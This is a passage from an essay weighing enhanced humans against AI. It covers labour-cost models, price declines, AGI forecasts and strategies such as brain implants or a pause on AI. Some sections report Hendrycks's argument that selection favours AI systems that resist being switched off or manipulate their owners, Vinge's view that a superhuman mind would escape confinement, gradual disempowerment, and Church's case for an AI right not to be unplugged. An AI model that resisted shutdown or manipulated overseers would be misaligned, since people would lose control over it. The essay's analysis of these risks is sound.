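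Agents had much less success when outside researchers asked them for complete pieces of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out similarly.

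Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly. Newer models have also appeared since. Even so, the test measures whether an expert would accept the finished work, which the companies' own figures leave out. The results don't contradict Anthropic's 26 per cent, because an agent can lead many well-defined tasks inside a laboratory and still fail to produce a paper worth publishing.

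In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers beat human ideas for training bad habits out of language models. Those agents could test their attempts against a numerical score, much as a chess engine can test its moves, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer. A researcher who is good at making that decision could leave the engineering to the agents and judge whether their experiments answer the question, which is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed in 1960.

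## Economic models of competition between enhanced humans and AI

A researcher who directs AI agents keeps her job only if she adds more value than her salary, so a better worker can lose to a cheaper one. Church also expected the cheapest way of doing each job to win. He thought a 20-watt brain compared well with a 100-kilowatt computer, but he told the Future of Life Institute that the comparison depended on how one counted everything required to support the brain. A brain needs a body, a home and about twenty years of upbringing, while a company can spread the cost of training an AI model over millions of copies.

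### Energy and cost per task

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. On tasks that AI could already do, the models running on those chips could match the output of about 7 million people. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, each "digital worker" uses about 96 watts around the clock, about the same as the 97 watts used by a person who eats 2,000 calories a day.

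An estimate based on Epoch AI's figures reduces the 5,000-fold gap in Church's wattages to about fivefold if only the brain's power use is counted, and eliminates it if the rest of the body's is included. The estimate is very rough because Epoch AI's range runs from 400,000 digital workers to 300 million, or from 1,700 watts each down to 2. These figures also leave out the support structures on both sides, such as farms and chip factories.

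Energy is a small part of the cost of a digital worker. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of its output uses about 3 cents of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even if everything in it lasted ten years, construction would cost four times as much per year as operation. Employing an enhanced human whose brain used no energy would therefore save almost nothing.

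Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-hour coding task at $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. By Ord's formula for time horizons, GPT-5 completes about 82 per cent of hour-long tasks, so each completed task costs $1.20 to $12. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each attempt for failure, that adds $8 to $17, which is more than the AI costs.

Pay differs from cost, since an engineer could in principle work for less. The lowest wage that would sustain her has to cover her living expenses and, over a lifetime, the cost of raising and educating her. Suppose it costs $500,000 to raise and educate her, she works 80,000 hours in her life, and she needs $30,000 a year to live on. Suppose also that a company spends $5 billion training a model and runs 7 million digital workers on it, eight hours a day for a year.

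| Cost per hour of work | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing or training | $6.25 | $0.24 |
| Keep, or the price of running the model | $15 | $1–10 |

Enhancement might add little to the cost of labor. A $50,000 procedure that lasted a worker's whole career would cost 63 cents an hour. If it doubled her output, the work she used to do in an hour would cost about $11 instead of about $21. She could then compete with GPT-5 at the top of its price range, but AI has become cheaper since GPT-5 came out.

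### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Researchers disagree about how much cheaper AI has become. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The economist Alex Tabarrok gives an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a set of hard science questions at about 30 cents per question, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents per question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, Church's best example of rapid progress in biology.

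*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year from April 2024 to November 2025. It attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline in price. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Zhu estimates that the price of a token from a model of constant quality fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though it didn't fall in the last seven months. Zhu's data can't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, and Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper.

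The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Gundlach's team follow the cheapest ways to get a given score, while Zhu also includes more expensive models. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's record of the cheapest options, so they can't refute the 13-fold figure. The faster estimates are more relevant here, because a person competing for work has to beat the cheapest AI that can do it. But they rely on test scores, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so a cheaper score doesn't guarantee equally cheap work.

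Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on the same tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. An enhanced person could therefore undercut AI for a time on work that only the newest models can do. She would have to keep moving to newer work, though, because the cost of matching a new record score falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first, slowing to 32 per cent after two years, according to the Hindustan Times.

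Long tasks give people more protection than these price cuts suggest. Suppose an employer keeps running an AI system until it succeeds, and can recognise success at no cost. If p is the price of attempting an hour of human work, t the length of the task in hours and H the system's time horizon, the average cost of a success is

p × t × 2^(t/H)

With p at $2, a price cut and a longer horizon have very different effects:

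| Length of task | AI with a 4-hour horizon | The same AI, 13 times cheaper | AI with an 8-hour horizon | Engineer at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2.38 | $0.18 | $2.18 | $75 |
| 8 hours | $64 | $4.92 | $32 | $600 |
| 40 hours | $81,920 | $6,302 | $2,560 | $3,000 |

For a week-long task, an engineer remains cheaper than the AI even if the AI's price falls 13-fold, but not if the AI's time horizon doubles. METR has measured time horizons doubling every few months, so the engineer's cost advantage may be brief.

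### The ceiling on wages

AI could make an enhanced person richer or poorer, depending on whether it complements her work or substitutes for it. Two things are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as with tea and coffee. They are complements if the fall increases demand for the other, as when cheaper cars increase demand for petrol.

Suppose a client will pay $1,000 for a building design that takes ten hours of drawing and one hour of an enhanced architect's judgement. If people do the drawing for $50 an hour, $500 is left for the architect. If AI does it for $2 an hour, $980 is left. AI is a complement to her judgement here, and she gains from every improvement in AI, provided few others have that judgement and AI can't supply it.

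If AI can do her whole job, it is a substitute, and its price sets the most that anyone need pay her:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of AI × hours the AI needs to do her hour's work

If an AI that costs $2 an hour can do in 3 minutes what a worker does in an hour, her wage can be at most $2 × 0.05, or 10 cents an hour. Enhancement that doubles her ability raises that limit to 20 cents. To earn $20 an hour, she would have to be 200 times as able as she was before enhancement.

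A fall in the price of AI lowers the ceiling again. At Roodman's rate, the price halves in a little over three months, which cancels the doubling of her ability. This takes roughly four or five months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, and 16 months at Zhu's rate, if cheaper tokens mean cheaper work. Developing and testing an implant takes longer than any of these.

### Comparative advantage

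The 10-cent ceiling assumes that anyone can rent as much AI as they want for $2 an hour. If computing power is scarce, its owners have to choose what to use it for, and that leaves work for people even if AI is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why countries trade.

Suppose an AI can write either 100 reports or 20 letters in an hour of computing, while an enhanced person can write one report or one letter in an hour. Each letter means five fewer reports if the AI writes it but only one fewer if the person does, so everyone gains if the person writes letters and the AI writes reports.

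She can be paid up to the value of five reports for a letter, because the AI would have to give up five reports to write it. If an hour of computing costs $2, a report costs 2 cents, so she can earn at most 10 cents a letter, as before. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from hiring her, but her wage may still be too low to live on. If computing were so scarce that an hour cost $2,000, she could earn $100 an hour.

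The computing needed to run AI has been scarce. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, roughly estimated that the AI chips installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of about 8 million people, on tasks the models could already do, compared with a billion knowledge workers worldwide. But chip makers can make more chips when prices are high. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

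As the supply of AI grows, people and AI also become less likely to keep to their own specialities. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that when one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative prices. The AI would then write letters as well as reports, and the person would have to match its price.

### Tasks only people can do

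Enhanced people do best in models where AI can't do some necessary task. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. If a factory is short only of safety inspections, more of anything else won't help it, and the inspectors can charge a great deal.

A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let H be the amount of work people do on one necessary task, M the amount machines do on another, and output

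Y = 2 / (1/H + 1/M)

When H is small, it holds back output however large M becomes. If competition pays each side for what its last unit of work adds, the results are:

| Human work (H) | Machine work (M) | Output | People's income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.92 | 3.84 | 98% |

Making machines 100 times as productive barely doubles output, and nearly all the gain goes to people. At that point, doubling people's ability almost doubles output again. In economic terms too, then, speeding up the person matters most in a hybrid. Software developers whose output depends on human review may be an early example.

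Jones and Tonetti argue that automation will speed up economic growth only gradually because weak links, the tasks in shortest supply, limit total output. Their result depends on two conditions. Doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and people keep doing some tasks for a long time. Enhanced people would do very well under those conditions. But a high price for a task that people still do, such as inspection, also gives AI developers a strong reason to automate it.

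Demand for human service could protect human workers even after AI can do everything they do. Chess fans still watch people play, although a phone plays better. Restrepo doubts that this preference for people extends very far. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most parents probably wouldn't. Sport is a better case for human work because spectators pay to see what a person can do, which AI can't provide however capable it becomes.

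The result depends on customers caring who does the work and being able to tell. It also gives enhanced people no obvious advantage over ordinary ones. Sports authorities ban many performance-enhancing drugs, and an audience might think less of a pianist if an implant steadied her hands.

### When AI can do everything

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson showed how AI could raise wages for years before lowering them. At first, computers take the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. As they take over more jobs, they increasingly replace people, and wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices do. Meanwhile, the economy grows at ten or more times its usual rate because manufacturers can make more machine workers. Hanson's result assumes that machines will eventually be able to do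 nearly all jobs at a falling cost, so rising wages today are not evidence against it.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, builds a more general model. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In his model, AI takes over all the work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or doing science. People may keep some of the work that doesn't have to expand, perhaps hospitality or live performance.

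If the machines in the small model learn to do the people's task as well as people do, the two groups stop limiting each other and their contributions add up. Total work is now 101, divided evenly between the two tasks, and output rises from about 2 to 50.5. People's income falls from 1.96 to 0.5, about 1 per cent of the total. Doubling people's ability raises their income to 1, or about 2 per cent.

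In Restrepo's model, people's wages can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, even in work that people still do. Labour's share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero as computing grows. By his figures, the world's computers can do about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain can do 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all human brains together still have at least 80,000 times as much capacity. He cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ calculations a second. If enhancement doubled everyone's capacity, computing would need one more doubling to reduce labour's share to the same level.

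Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. He reasons that some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much to stay. The wage could still be 10 cents an hour if AI makes goods so cheap that 10 cents buys more than a day's pay does now.

The proof requires computing and human labour to be the only scarce inputs. If farms in the zone without AI have to bid against data centres for land and electricity, people might not be able to produce as much as before. Restrepo thinks AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. Enhanced people would need as much food as anyone else, so whether they could live on their wages would depend on the supply of land and energy, and very little on their intelligence.

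The transition could be rough, depending on what limits AI. If the limit is computing power, AI takes over gradually and people have time to move to other work. If the limit is algorithms, a company may automate a skill as soon as its software can do it, and people with that skill lose their high pay at once. Parents choosing an embryo would have to guess which skills would still pay well in the late 2040s.

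### Owning the AI

In all of these wage models, people who own AI can prosper while their own work becomes nearly worthless. Suppose two people work 2,000 hours a year at the wage ceiling of 10 cents an hour. One has her ability doubled and owns nothing, and she earns $400. The other is unenhanced but receives $100,000 a year from shares in AI, which brings his income to $100,200. If she owned the same shares, her enhancement would make her only $200 better off than he is, so enhanced owners would prosper almost entirely because of what they own.

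People's income would depend on which assets they own. Rivals can soon match a leading AI model at a fraction of its price, so last year's model may earn very little. In Restrepo's economic model, the income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Enhancement could still help someone acquire computing power. A person who earned a high wage for five years before AI caught up with her could invest her savings in data centres and keep receiving income from them after she lost her lead.

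Ownership protects people only while courts enforce it and owners can control what they own. Two arguments about competition beyond wages give reasons to doubt that these conditions would hold.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection needs variation, some continuity from one generation to the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems differ from each other, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the systems that work best. Fitness here means how widely a system spreads, so an AI system that is worse than an enhanced person could still be fitter because it is much quicker to copy.

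Hendrycks expects competition to push owners out of decision-making. In his scenario, a company checks its AI's decisions carefully at first, then less as months pass without a mistake, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. He also expects selection to favour systems that are hard to switch off, or that manipulate their owners into overestimating how useful the systems are. Enhanced owners might notice such manipulation more often, but oversight would still take them time, and a rival who skipped it could grow faster.

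Selection can benefit the people doing the selecting, as when farmers spread wheat around the world by planting the varieties that served them best. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on AI becoming able to influence its own selection, and on competition being too strong for companies or governments to insist on safer systems. Enhanced owners could lose control of their AI if both are true, but if either is false, ordinary owners might keep control too.

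*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any AI trying to take power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less reason to consider their interests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises Duvenaud's prediction that companies would stop hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and that people who still have jobs would spend more and more of their time accepting an AI's suggestions.

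Enhanced owners would be safer than workers, because a government that taxes AI companies depends on them. But a government with AI soldiers and officials could take the data centres it needed, because it would no longer need their owners. Owners who relied on AI to manage their investments and tell them how to vote might keep their wealth but make few decisions themselves. Enhancement would help to the extent that they understood the advice better, which is a stronger reason for it than the extra $200 a year.

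### The enhanced rat race

Enhanced people would also compete with each other. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones and computers, so that the best one looked clumsy after five years. Many people couldn't upgrade, because parents choose an embryo only once and implants can be hard to replace or add later. Neural implants may work best in young children, as cochlear implants do for children born deaf, because the brain has to learn to interpret the signals. Surgery in adults can leave scar tissue that rules out a later device.

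Each enhanced cohort would soon fall behind the next. People now stay at their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years, and Sparrow suggests this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would work furiously for those years, then fall further behind for the rest of their lives. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and argues that it could be rational to want some enhancements banned even if each would benefit the person who got it.

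Sparrow accepts that the problem would be mild if enhancement improved over decades, since older people already give way to younger ones at about that pace. Measured progress has been slow enough to make the rat race unlikely soon, but such slow progress would let AI overtake enhanced people. Enhancement would have to improve very quickly to keep up with AI, and most enhanced people would then be obsolete compared with younger ones, even if the newest cohort kept its lead over AI.

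Sparrow points out that upgrading everyone would be very expensive. If an implant costs $50,000 including surgery, fitting one to each of about 170 million American workers would cost $8.5 trillion. Repeating this every five years would cost an average of $1.7 trillion a year, or about $5 for each hour worked. Every extra person needs another operation, whereas a company can spread the cost of a new AI model over more digital workers. If it spends $5 billion on the model and runs it as 7 million digital workers, each upgrade costs about $700. If it runs ten times as many, each costs about $70.

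Some enhancements would be easier to replace. Sparrow's examples are an exoskeleton, which its owner can exchange for a better one, and a drug that reduces the need for sleep.

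## Forecasts, and the strategies built on them

Whether enhanced people would be obsolete from the start depends on when strong enhancement becomes available and what AI can do by then. Scientists and futurists have been guessing at both for decades, and some of their guesses are old enough to check.

### Early predictions

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Success by any of his four routes (AI, computer networks, interfaces or biology) would count. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop the year before, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw processing power.

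Vinge was right that nothing of the kind would appear before 2005, and his other date, 2030, is four years away. He meant minds that would drive progress themselves and create still cleverer minds, too fast for people to control. High test scores would not be enough, because he thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. AI companies report that their systems do a growing share of AI research, but people still direct it.

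Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building pure AI, though he didn't predict which would succeed first. His expectation looks wrong for implants and genetic enhancement, but more accurate for networks and interfaces, since billions of people now think with the help of the internet. However, much of what they have gained recently comes from the AI they use online.

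In an interview published by Gizmodo (2016), the futurist Michael Anissimov guessed that AI would come before amplified human intelligence because AI research is much cheaper and cleaner. AI researchers work with paper and code, while serious amplification would require brain surgery and experimental implants that might cause seizures, insanity or death. He said that most of the useful amplification research was illegal. He also warned that people are biased towards expecting amplification first because films and video games have so many enhanced heroes.

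Anissimov seems to have been right about the order, but his dates have held up less well. He thought both technologies might not arrive until the 2060s, the 2070s or later, which is late for AI by most current forecasts. He may have been too optimistic about implants. He said they would need over 1,000 times the roughly 1,000 connections they had at the time, and that this would take at least 15 to 20 years. The number of electrodes in human trials has doubled about every six years, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take about 60 years.

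Alice Albrecht's prediction is the easiest to check. A cognitive neuroscientist who founded a company to augment human intelligence with AI, she wrote in *Every* in January 2024 that language models would soon plateau, and that cyborgs were therefore the better path to superintelligence. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year, faster than before. She gave no date, so a plateau could still come, but AI has improved for nearly three years without one. Combining people and machines more closely might still be a good idea, but it now needs a different justification.

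Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Those who expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. Forecasters may have corrected for this error since, so today's forecasts won't necessarily share it.

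### Surveys of experts

Researchers who survey experts usually ask when AI will match people, not whether enhanced people could stay ahead of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) came fairly close to comparing routes to advanced intelligence in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They polled people at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and got 35 responses, a rate of about 41 per cent. One question was "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose whole brain emulation, 12 chose a machine substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one.

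That is close enough to an even split that it could be chance. All three answer options were also types of machine, so a respondent who expected genetically enhanced people to get there first could not say so. The eight votes for emulation support the human side only if emulations count as human.

The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks by 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely IBM's Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* the following month, and the median answer was 64.5 per cent. People who had thought a lot about machine intelligence were only mildly confident in Watson weeks before it beat the champions, though one contest is a poor test of a forecaster.

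In 2020 Perry told Church that leading AI researchers gave even odds of AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports a median of 2050, but for a different question. Its panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for at most five times what a person would cost.

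The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the expert put a quarter of the probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. The median superforecaster's halfway year was 2047. These dates all assume that AGI arrives this century, so the expert's overall chance reaches 50 per cent later than 2050. That happens when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, or in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians.

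The panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Eighteen days later METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, AI would get from three hours to eight in about six months, though METR's tasks are too short to check this reliably. Software is only one of the occupations in the institute's definition of AGI, so the experts could greatly underestimate the pace of progress in coding and still be right about 2050.

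Under a looser definition of AGI, the forecast dates are much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five. Yet 52 per cent also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so many of them must expect that breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

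Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025, he had said it could be five to ten years off. He acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI seriously. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

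Hassabis has a high standard for AGI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Church had used Einstein's 1905 work as an example of what people can do and machines can't. Hassabis sets nearly the same test and still expects AGI before the end of the decade.

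### A child born in 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast a narrower event, the arrival of what they call the automated coder. This happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

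Suppose parents choose an embryo for its predicted intelligence and the child is born in 2027.

| Forecast | Date | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 | 1 |
| AGI, Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | 1 or 2 |
| Automated coder, Lifland's median | Mid-2030 | 3 |
| AGI, experts' one-in-four date | 2039 | 12 |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | 20 |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | 23 |
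| AGI, experts' three-in-four date | 2065 | 38 |

The experts' and superforecasters' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

Kokotajlo and the panel forecast different events, so the gap between one year old and 23 doesn't measure how much they disagree. An AI company could do without its programmers while AI was still bad at practising law or running a school. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a separate date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

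An automated coder could speed up AI research while the child is learning to walk, and AGI by the institute's definition would be competing with her for her first job. Even if the panel is right about 2050, she would start work, with a gain of a few IQ points, at about the time AGI arrived. She would have a full career before AGI only if it arrived in about 2090 or later.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to date the automated coder. Let U be the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and suppose that U − 1 doubles every d months. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of V, it arrives after

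months = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are U = 2, d = 5 and V = 20, which give a wait of about 21 months. The result depends heavily on U, which is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo takes a rough lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study, which would extend the wait to 44 months, when the child would still be no more than three or four.

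Two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede they could have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The forecasters also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government that slowed AI would delay these dates without proving them wrong about what was possible.

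### Relying on the human lead

Church's 2020 forecast seems to imply that nobody needs to slow AI down, because enhanced people will stay ahead anyway. He didn't draw that conclusion himself, and by 2025 he wanted researchers to go very slowly on AGI.

The strategy can work only if people are still ahead at whatever decides the outcome, and if enhancement then keeps pace with AI or AI levels off first. It could also fail because people may not notice that their lead is shrinking until little of it is left, and laws take time to pass. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. An AI that doubles its ability every four months would do so nine times in that period.

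Someone can also oppose slowing AI without expecting people to win. Vinge thought that each advance in automation gave such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. He also doubted that people could confine a superhuman mind, which he compared to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards and would surely find a way out within a few years of his own time. He thought people could only set good initial conditions. But bans can hold for a while. Since He Jiankui went to prison in China over his gene-edited babies, no country has set up a programme to produce more. A ban on AI may be harder to maintain, because AI might give a government a quick advantage over its rivals, which edited babies don't.

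### Joining people to AI

Musk presented Neuralink in 2019 as a way to achieve symbiosis with AI. He argued that even harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough implant would give them the option of advancing with it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He thought a merger of people and machines was probably the best outcome, and reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put it between 2025 and 2075. But he also counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merging, and by that definition some people merged years ago. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to connect with neurons using ultrasound and molecules instead of implanted electrodes.

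In their book *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt discussed "coevolution", in which people would alter themselves with implants or genetic engineering to keep up with AI. They were wary of it, partly because it could divide humanity into groups with very unequal power.

An implant is worth the surgery only if it lets a healthy person do something with AI that she can't do through a screen. She also has to improve the AI's results, or competitors will leave people out, and she has to be in charge. Musk's version, in which people go along for the ride, could succeed on its own terms even if AI made all the decisions and people only shared the benefits.

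Connecting people to AI doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, but it still requires waiting for surgery. Neuralink went from 12 trial participants in September 2025 to about 30 in November 2026, a doubling time of just under 11 months. At that rate, a million people would have its implants in about 2040. That would be extraordinary growth for a brain operation, but those people would still be a tiny minority of everyone AI affects.

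### Slowing AI while people get cleverer

Yudkowsky and Soares instead want enhanced people to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they propose first shutting down the most advanced AI development and then making some researchers smart enough to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists who believed they were close to making gold had the same problem, but they could fail and try again, whereas a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people who notice their own wishful thinking so reliably that when they expect an idea to work, it does. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or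 the mathematician John von Neumann might manage this.

Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. His record shows that very clever people can be right on little evidence, but it gives less reason to think they can tell when they are right.

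AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which automated researchers beat human ideas, is some evidence against this. But those researchers had a numerical score to improve, and nobody has a score that measures whether a superintelligence is safe.

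None of this requires enhanced people to be better than AI at everything, or to stay ahead of it. They have to be good enough at one task, once, before the pause ends:

length of pause ≥ years to enhance people + years to train them + years to solve alignment

Suppose parents start selecting embryos for this purpose in 2030, the children are ready for research at 25, and they need 15 years to solve the problem. The pause then has to last until about 2070. If biologists found a way to enhance trained adults and needed ten years to develop it, a pause until about 2055 would be enough. AI's rate of improvement doesn't affect how long the pause must last, because the pause stops that improvement.

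If Anyone Builds It states that enhancement can't substitute for the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares think even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't align a superintelligence during an arms race, and they don't expect such people to win a race six years from now. They offer enhancement as the most promising of several ways to use the time a pause would give, and invite people who dislike enhancement to support a shutdown anyway.

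Small gains also matter more for this purpose than in a race. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points and scores kept their usual bell curve, people above 160 would become about four times as common. That would do little to keep the average person level with AI, but it could greatly enlarge the pool of possible alignment researchers. A 5-point rise wouldn't reliably produce anyone beyond Einstein's level. That would take much stronger enhancement than embryo selection offers now.

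The pause is the hardest part of the strategy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, supports the strategy but says nobody knows how to persuade nearly everyone to refrain from building AGI for a century. He thinks cleverer people would help, because the public would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were curing cancer and ageing. But those geniuses would take decades to arrive, so they couldn't help start the pause.

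He also borrows an argument called the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if their current intelligence were exactly the safest level, so making them more intelligent probably helps. This is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to enhancement on instinct, but a change in either direction can do harm if it disturbs something people have adapted to. tsvibt doesn't treat the test as proof.

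### Whether approval gets easier

All three strategies depend on what governments allow. Church told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that ethics approval for changing people, as with gene therapies and brain interfaces, was getting easier, and that approval for work on advanced AI would get harder. He expected AI to attract sympathy as well as fear. He thought a computer that could reason as well as a person with an IQ of 70 should get that person's rights, including the right to vote and the right not to be unplugged.

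Regulators have become more open to gene editing and brain implants for people who are ill. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with gene editing designed for him alone, and Neuralink has permission for a larger trial of its implant in paralysed patients. That permission doesn't cover making healthy people more intelligent.

Editing embryos to make babies remains off limits in the countries best equipped to do it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual budgets to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications, and British law forbids the practice. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. American clinics can offer intelligence scores for embryo selection without federal approval, but British clinics may not choose embryos by such scores.

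A company that wants to raise intelligence can still do so much more easily in software than in people. In the United States or the European Union, it doesn't need a regulator's approval to train a more capable model, as it would to test a new brain implant. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law signed that September makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These rules are stricter than any Church would have seen in 2020, so he was right that AI would face more regulation.

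Lawmakers have shown little of the sympathy Church expected. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Fear has changed opinion more than sympathy has. Playtech reports that almost 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced AI. But according to The Free Press Journal, Hassabis told an interviewer that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

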